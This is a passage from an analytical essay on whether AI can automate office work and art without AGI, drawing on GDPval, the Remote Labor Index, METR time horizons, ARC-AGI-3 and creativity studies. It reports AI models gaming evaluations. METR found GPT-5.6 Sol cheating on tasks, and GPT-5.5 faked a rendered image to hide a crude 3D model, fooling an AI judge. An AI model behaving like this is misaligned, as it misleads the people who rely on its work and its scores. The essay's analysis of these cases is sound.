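So far, Goertzel's guess about driving looks right, at least for cities. Waymo's cars do nearly all of a taxi driver's driving, and nobody would call them AGI. People supply the general intelligence the system lacks by choosing the streets, studying the failures and answering queries from the cars. There are so few of these people that needing them won't matter to an employer deciding whether to keep its drivers. But the system still needs them, so driving is evidence that machines can do *most* of a job without AGI, not all of it. Driving also suggests that automation takes time, since the leading company has only about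 4,000 cars more than four years after Goertzel's guess, despite a clear commercial incentive.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Much of what an office worker knows is true only in that office, whereas a red light means the same thing in Nashville as in San Diego. For example, one client says there is no hurry but is furious if the work isn't done by Friday, and the finance director reads only the first page. These things come up every week, so for the employee they are not part of the job's long tail, but they are new to a language model because nobody outside the building knows them. The employee learned them from two or three awkward episodes, far less data than developers usually use to train a model.

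Patel (2025), the podcaster who asked Douglas and Bricken whether models could learn on the job, set out the full objection in a June 2025 essay. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models. He asked the models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, all short tasks with text as input and output. He rated them five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he showed it his own rewrites, it made good suggestions until the session ended.

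Patel compared starting afresh each time to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one try, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. He thinks improving with practice matters more at work than raw intelligence.

For this reason he rejected Bricken's five-year prediction. He thought that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He accepted that AI would take over many tasks. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned what he liked.

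Patel's 25 per cent is a guess, like Goertzel's 80 and 95 per cent, and it comes from one small media business. Editing a podcast depends unusually heavily on one man's taste, whereas a clerk who matches invoices to purchase orders has less to learn about the boss's preferences. Even so, the objection applies to some part of almost any office job, and it explains why a model can do well on each of a worker's tasks separately and still be a poor replacement for the worker.

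### Can a model learn a workplace?

The simplest remedy is a longer context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. If the context held six months of corrections, all of them would be available to the model. Patel's experience suggests that this works within a session. But a longer context takes more computing power, so in long sessions developers have the model replace the earlier text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the reason for it was not in the summary.

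Notes that a model saves for its next session can lose details in the same way. Patel expected these notes to work worst outside programming, where less of the work is text.

Another option is retrieval, in which the system keeps the full record of past work, searches it for passages relevant to each new task, and adds them to the context. This would have preserved the reason for Patel's improvement, provided the search found it. Much like nearest-neighbour matching over the firm's own history, retrieval fails when the useful precedent does not resemble the new task.

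Developers can also keep training the model after it has started work, so that experience changes its weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, described a crude version of this in a reply to Patel. Developers would run an extra round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the job itself. He expected something more elegant to replace it later.

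Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. He suspects that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust. Models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably, especially when they are also trying to score well on that judgement, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. If he is right, some of Patel's problems came from a gap in the products on sale. But Greenblatt agreed that AI was unlikely to automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

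Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that, in his experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make it do something, the problem stays solved. A firm that spends a month setting up a model to follow its house style may not have to repeat the effort, as it would have to train a replacement when an employee leaves. The setup can therefore be worthwhile even if the model learns slowly.

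In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel supported his view by pointing out that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build training environments where models practised using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that either models would soon learn such skills on the job, which would make the practice pointless, or they would not, in which case AGI was not close. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, with partial versions arriving much sooner.

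Patel's argument is about how near AGI is, and it does not rule out automation without AGI. Developers can afford to teach a model Excel in advance, but not the preferences of a single podcaster. If models cannot learn on the job, people will still do the work that is too specific or too small in scale for anyone to build training for, and there may be a great deal of it.

### Patel's change of forecast

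In the June 2025 essay, Patel chose 2028 as the date at which he would take an even bet on an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He chose 2032 for an AI that could learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does.

On 13 November 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about the pace of progress. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

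Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that this progress has been strongest where a computer can check the answer, and that models have shown little ability to produce deep new questions. He argues that AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can measure. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because its researchers used AI.

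Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to Patel in June 2025. He expected AI to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028 because by then it would be speeding up the research needed to achieve this.

Patel has not withdrawn his objection about jobs. Eleven days after the new forecast, he repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects narrow systems that are good at AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, leading to AI that is capable in the general way people are.

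Goertzel and Patel therefore disagree about the order of events. Goertzel thinks systems without general intelligence can take over most jobs, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Patel thinks such systems can take over AI research, that this will produce something like AGI, and that only then will machines be able to replace employees such as his editor. If Patel is right, automating a large part of white-collar work does require AGI in practice, but AGI will arrive soon.

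Patel's forecast depends on whether research that improves measurable scores also produces the ability to learn on the job. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Learning a game is closer to what he wants from an editor, but a game has a score. An editor has to learn what Patel likes from his remarks and facial expressions over six months, so a test of that would take six months to run.

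## What happens when AI systems are given real paid work?

Testing whether a model could replace Patel's editor might take six months, but plenty of paid work consists of tasks that take hours or days. Since 2025, researchers have given AI systems thousands of these tasks and compared the results with professionals' work.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest of these tests. It covers 44 occupations with combined pay of about $3 trillion a year. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, by taking the mostly digital occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

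Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one such task in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a potential client a quote. The model gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces the quote as a spreadsheet.

Another expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Each comparison took over an hour, and experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work occasionally included its name.

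The best of the seven models in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional's work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons judged by experts. Models often lost for mundane reasons, such as ignoring part of the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Prompting it to check its work, partly by looking at the finished pages as images, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties.

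GDPval leaves out manual work, as well as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private software or talking to other people. The model receives everything it needs at the start and submits its work once. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. So the 74 per cent figure applies to tasks that somebody has already defined and gathered the materials for, and in many jobs this preparation takes up a good part of the day.

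### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used finished commercial work instead of tasks written for a test. They paid freelancers from the website Upwork for samples of past projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. Each has a brief, the input files and the product the professional delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D models, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

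Three evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with the professional's. A project counted as automated if most of them thought the AI's version was at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

Almost none of the AI systems' work passed evaluation in 2025. The best system, an agent called Manus, successfully completed 2.5 per cent of the projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent. Evaluators found that 46 per cent of the AI products were of poor quality, 36 per cent had missing parts and about 18 per cent had corrupted files. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

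The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by July 2026 was 15.8 per cent, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. These models are already a generation old, and their successors probably score higher.

Some of the rise comes from giving models more time, software and feedback. In the first round, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But most of the rise probably comes from better models, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even though it had much more time and software than the first models.

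The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. Suppose a client tried the model first on a project with the average price of $633 and hired a freelancer whenever it failed. With a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the client would avoid an average of about $100 in freelancer's fees (0.158 × $633). If each attempt cost the full $150, trying the model first would lose money, even before counting the client's time. For this approach to save money, the model would have to be cheaper, or the client would have to know which projects it was likely to get right.

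### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026, the best AI scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so the grading rule explains little of the gap.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on freelance projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. Length therefore does not seem to explain the gap with GDPval, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a test of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert only about two hours. The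 best score was 30 per cent, far below GDPval's, although the makers of APEX-Agents deliberately selected tasks that are hard for models.

The type of product matters more. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, delivered as text or office files, and language models have been good at both for some time. Freelance projects mostly produce visual or audio work, and the model has to notice for itself when a video stutters or a wall is in the wrong place. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to models being unable to check and correct such work. The models also could not use Photoshop or Autodesk's Fusion, because neither runs on the Linux computers they used.

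A client may also reject a whole project because one part is unacceptable. One commission in the index required a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. The chance of failure grows with the number of parts, as it does with the number of steps in a long task. A model that does each of five parts acceptably 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes only about 8 per cent of its projects, even though it can often do any one part. At 90 per cent per part it completes 59 per cent, so low scores on whole projects may rise quickly as models improve at each part.

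Neither test includes the conversations in which a client works out what they want. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The evaluation group METR measures length directly, mostly for programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. Then it runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. A curve of this kind can be written as

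*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. If *b* were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. It is also only an average. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes under the original method. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

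METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached five hours and 20 minutes, though the plausible range was from under three hours to about 12. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued for the seven months between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon would be a little over 16 hours.

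METR did not get one clear answer when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve, METR (2026) reported that the model's detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026), more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An employer who wanted the work done properly would care about the lower number, though a careless employer might not notice the cheating.

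METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not hard enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It also warns against concluding that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do a professional's daily work. Its tasks are clearly specified and need no background, so the right comparison is with a new employee or a freelancer on the first day. Models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

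### Software, the most advanced case

Programmers have gone furthest in handing whole projects to AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days to convert the roughly 535,000 lines of code, with one engineer supervising.

The code-hosting company GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

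Both projects are far larger than anything in the Remote Labor Index, but they suit AI agents unusually well. The old program determines what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. The agents also work in text, and programmers have put an enormous amount of Zig, Rust and other code on the internet. In Goertzel's terms, the work is well inside the scope of the training data, even though nobody had written these particular programs.

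People decided the rewrites were worth doing, chose the new language, supervised the agents and took responsibility for the result. At Anthropic, engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. According to a company securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions that September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

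Neither figure measures how much of an engineer's job Claude does. The 90 per cent figure covers only code, and engineers also decide what to build, look into complaints and argue about priorities. Writing 45 times as much code also doesn't mean producing 45 times as much useful software, since agents can write long programs as easily as short ones. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in reporting high figures. Still, software engineers used to write most of their code by hand, and those at Anthropic have largely stopped, without the company having to settle whether Claude is an AGI.

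### A test of unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that Chollet created, was designed to be unfamiliar, unlike the work described above. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that almost everyone has. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried them on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

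TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all scored below 1 per cent on the test when it launched in March 2026. A month earlier, the best score on GDPval was 74 per cent. So models could match or beat experts at most of a broad set of office tasks while failing almost completely at games that ordinary people can learn. This is good evidence for Goertzel's claim, at least for office work that somebody has already specified.

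The low scores rose within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, both in July, and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in early September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying every possible move. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. This is hard to describe as matching new cases to recorded ones, unless the matching is very abstract.

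Memory made a large difference. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could also use OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. Some of its apparent difficulty with new problems came from failing to keep track of them. Patel made a similar complaint about his podcast tools, although a game lasts much less than six months.

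If skill at novelty were what held models back at work, a jump like this should have brought a similar jump in work scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for three models on several tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
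| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 56.4% | 63.4% |

The models rank in the same order in every row except medicine, so the two kinds of skill seem to rise together, but at very different rates. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, scores rose by 92 points on unfamiliar games, 1.4 on software engineering, and 2.6 on OpenAI's internal design tasks. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. The models were also released in the order shown, and newer models tend to be better at most things, so the shared ranking does not show that skill at novelty improves work. AutomationBench is the most suggestive of a link, because its score more than doubled.

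A model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar problem may also do badly on another. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 81.7 per cent on the second, but 2.6 per cent on the third. The first two versions consist of puzzles with no moves to explore, and what the model had learned about them did not carry over to the games in the third. Astra's skill at the games might similarly not extend to other formats. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations outside them.

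### Is the real line between measurable and unmeasurable work?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the debate over what counts as AGI a distraction. They argue that machines can take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious or difficult, and that people will keep the work nobody can measure.

One model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while the cost of checking depends on human time and experience. Machines safely take over work that is cheap both to automate and to check. Work that is hard to automate stays with people, whether or not anyone can check it. The danger lies in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because firms will be tempted to use the output without checking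 it.

The record in software fits this proposal well. Automatic tests let developers train models on programming and let users quickly see whether the code works. The proposal also explains why models might remain poor at common, well-recorded work, which Goertzel's argument does not. For example, millions of people have written about managing staff, but there is no quick way to tell whether a manager handled a difficult conversation well.

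GDPval fits less well. Its graders judged style and relevance as well as accuracy and agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, yet models approached expert level there first. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94 per cent of the time, and models did badly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because evaluators agree easily when nearly every product is obviously bad. When the same evaluators had to choose between two AI products or call a tie, they agreed only 57 per cent of the time.

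A good measure is also not sufficient for automation. ARC-AGI-3 has an exact score, yet in March 2026 the best models scored close to zero. The proposal is consistent with this if a metric only makes automation possible eventually, and six months later models had nearly solved the test. But "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute. Catalini and colleagues add that AI keeps turning unmeasured things into data, so any newly automated task can be reclassified as one that had become measurable. "AGI-hard" has the same defect. To test either idea, somebody has to classify the tasks before AI systems try them.

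Their point about checking has better support. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it to match their verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3 per cent. For the bathroom commission, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is another example of a model satisfying a measure without doing what its makers wanted.

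Whether a model saves an expert time depends partly on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an expert *H* hours, checking a model's attempt takes *v* hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability *q*. An expert who tries the model first and redoes the work when it fails spends an average of *v* + (1 − *q*)*H* hours. This saves time whenever *q* is greater than *v*/*H*. With GDPval's seven-hour tasks and one hour of checking, a model is worth trying if it succeeds more than about 14 per cent of the time, leaving aside the cost of running it. However, GDPval's graders could compare the attempt with a professional's version, which an ordinary client does not have. Checking a complicated tax return from scratch may take an accountant almost as long as preparing one, in which case even a very good model saves little time.

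It is therefore best to ask how easily work can be checked, as well as how much generality it requires. Processing invoices and editing Patel's videos are both familiar work, but invoices are easy to check, while only Patel can judge the edits. An ARC-AGI-3 game is unfamiliar but easy to check. Deciding what a new company should make is also unfamiliar, and the decision may take years to judge. The evidence so far suggests that models do best when work is both familiar and easy to check, and that easy checking can make up for a good deal of unfamiliarity.

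### Can a test of paid work detect general intelligence?

Mazeika and colleagues think a high enough score could indicate general skills. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other jobs those people then learned. The researchers argue that a system that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to take over new jobs as they appeared.

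The argument depends mostly on the condition about overfitting, which means doing well on particular examples without learning anything that applies to others. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, so a model cannot memorise the answers. But a developer could train a model on thousands of other animated advertisements and floor plans, and the model's score would rise even if it had not become more general. Goertzel's closed-scope system could in principle score 100 per cent. GDPval has the same limitation, because experienced professionals based its tasks on the work they already do.

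A low score is also not very informative, because an AI that delivers a corrupted file may lack intelligence, the right software, or the habit of opening its files before sending them.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models improved on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found mostly broad, continuous progress and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, which would be expected if developers were teaching models one occupation at a time. This suggests that models are gaining abilities that many kinds of work share, though developers could produce the same pattern by adding training data for every occupation at once.

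Leaving whole occupations out of the training data is hard, but researchers could test a model on projects that depend on a law, product or tool introduced after its training data ended. They could give the model the relevant documents and compare its results with those on equally difficult older projects. If it did about as well on both, familiarity with the work could not be the main reason for its success.

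## Does automating art require AGI?

In his Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Goertzel described a similar test for music, with a much earlier cutoff. He imagined a model trained on all the music up to 1900 and nothing later, and said it would never invent progressive jazz, hip hop or grindcore. If someone asked it to combine West African rhythm with Western classical music, it might set a Bach fugue to a West African beat. He thought the result could be interesting but would not be the deeper fusion that produced jazz.

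He added that almost none of the music industry needs this kind of invention. Companies need background music for games, advertisements and films, and listeners want pop songs. He considers AI music generators good enough for all of this already, though record labels and musicians don't want them. So a machine might be able to make most of the art people pay for even if it can't start a new style.

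### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a Bach fugue with a West African beat. Exploratory creativity finds new things within the rules of an existing style, such as a blues solo that nobody has played before. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that artists can make things the old style did not allow. One of Boden's examples was Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the rule that a piece of music has a home key.

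Goertzel's claim about the music industry concerns combination and exploration, while his claim about jazz and hip hop concerns transformation. The line between these kinds of creativity is blurry. Jazz, for example, began partly as a combination of blues, ragtime, marches and hymns. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel distinguished blending two ideas by their deep structure from blending them by their surface features. He admitted that it is not always easy to tell which kind of blending produced a finished picture or paragraph.

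His colleague Alexey Potapov gave image models as an example. The models of the time could draw a cat-dragon or glowing pink grass without having seen one, because they could combine visual features. Potapov expected them to fail at drawing a spaceship using a planet's gravity to change course, unless they had seen pictures of it, because drawing this requires working out how the ship would move.

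A short program could delete rules of harmony at random and produce thousands of systems that no composer has tried, but nearly all of them would sound unpleasant. Schoenberg found a rule whose removal left something worth listening to. AI systems have recently proved famous mathematical conjectures, but software can check a proof, whereas nothing comparable can check whether a new style is good.

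### Making what people buy

Machines were already fairly good at exploring existing styles in 2023. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, recorded that November, Goertzel described models his team had fine-tuned to play blues guitar. He thought their solos would pass a music college exam, because they left the scale now and then and came back in time. But he did not rank them with Jimi Hendrix, or with Allan Holdsworth, who invented new chords and scales and worked out how to make them moving.

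Rutt's team was building a screenwriting tool. He said people in the film industry had compared its scripts to a journeyman screenwriter's first draft, although a person still had to supply the original idea and make choices along the way. Both men were describing their own projects, so blind tests are better evidence.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) tested whether people could tell AI poems from human ones. They had ChatGPT imitate ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Allen Ginsberg, and did not select the best results. The 1,634 participants identified the author as human or machine correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery suspect that non-expert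 readers prefer poems they can understand at once, and that they mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence caused by a machine.

Expert readers are harder to please, but they can still prefer AI writing to human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested writers from creative writing programmes against AI models at imitating 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers compared passages of up to 450 words without knowing who had written them. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI version for both style and quality.

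The results for pictures are less decisive. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) reports a survey in which people misclassified 40 per cent of 232 Cubist examples and 38 per cent of 922 Impressionist ones. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50 per cent. The models imitated modern styles better than Renaissance, Baroque or Rococo painting. They also had trouble with naïve art, whose flat spaces and odd proportions conflict with the realism that developers usually train for.

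An image model may not need much art to learn from. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model that was trained without any art and then shown a few examples of a style. It copied the style about as well as models trained on large collections of art. The model was exploring a style that somebody else had invented, but the result means that models might be able to imitate an artist's new style almost as soon as a few works are public.

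Much commercial art was imitative before machines made any of it. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) argues that work such as Thomas Kinkade's paintings was already a form of style transfer, which means redoing a picture in a given style. If so, a machine that makes decorative pictures for hotel bedrooms does not need to be very original to match human work.

All these tests compare single poems, passages or pictures, but commercial artists usually have to deliver a whole commission. In July 2026, AI systems still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which were visual. So Goertzel's view that commercial music is a solved problem doesn't extend to all commercial art. But the AI systems' failures had little to do with inventing a style.

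### Why the output tends to be banal

In the 2023 paper, Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a beat poem about the beauty of failure. The poem included fitting details, such as jazz and smoky dens, but came in tidy verses with simple rhythms. He asked for less cliché and more literary quality, but got much the same. He found far more life in Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure" than in these poems, though he did not consider it one of Ginsberg's best.

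Goertzel attributes this banality to the same cause as the models' made-up facts. A language model learns to predict a likely continuation, which is often neither true nor interesting. The host of The Jim Rutt Show compared the output to an average of everything anyone has said, though he admitted that this was a gross overstatement.

The mathematics supports a weaker version of this explanation. When a model writes, it does not have to choose the likeliest word. If it gives word *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, the program usually picks that word with probability

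*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all possible words and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the program picks them at those rates. At 0.5 the rates become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the writing gets more predictable. At 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 per cent, and the least likely word turns up almost twice as often as before. But the temperature can't distinguish an unlikely word that is brilliant from one that is silly. If they have the same probability, both become more common.

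At a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor would use clichés as often as the people it learned from, which is fairly often, but it would also occasionally write a line as odd as Ginsberg's. So prediction alone can't explain why every poem Goertzel got was bland. Developers also train chatbots to give answers most people will like, which probably removes much of the oddness.

Training a model on unusual writers can make its output less bland. Goertzel's rock band used lyrics from small models trained on the science fiction of Philip K. Dick and on Goertzel's own writing. He found them stranger and more useful than GPT-4's poems, and when he had ChatGPT tidy up a similar text, the result read like a self-help book. Still, he called the lyrics "bald imitation" of inventive writers. The experts' change of preference in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues fits this pattern. In both cases,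 fine-tuning reduced blandness by moving the model towards a style that a person had already created.

### Good work that is too much alike

Work can also be good individually but monotonous in bulk. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, even though several of the models came from competing companies and the researchers used settings meant to encourage variety.

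The same thing can happen to people who use AI for ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Those by writers with access to AI ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas also resembled one another more than those by people who worked alone.

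A publisher who needs one story would welcome AI's help, but a culture that gets most of its stories this way might have fewer unusual ones for new styles to grow from. Doshi and Hauser's experiment used a 2023 model and stories of about eight sentences, so it can't show whether this happens over years, when writers also react against whatever has become common.

### Models trained only on the past

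Training a model only on knowledge up to a certain date tests more directly whether it can go beyond what it has learned. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying that a system that succeeded "would be AGI".

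Testing an ordinary model on past breakthroughs doesn't work, because its training data already describes them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model was given two rival explanations of the same findings, such as Einstein's account of relativistic mass and Lorentz's account based on the aether, and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the theory. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the researchers left the names in and 48 per cent when they disguised them, and guessing would have given 50. Even with the names disguised, it got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever letters are used. The model is small by current standards and the test had only five cases, but a larger model would presumably recognise more from memory.

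Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens, nearly all from digitised library books. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a much smaller model, Mr. Chatterbox, trained only on 28,035 Victorian books.

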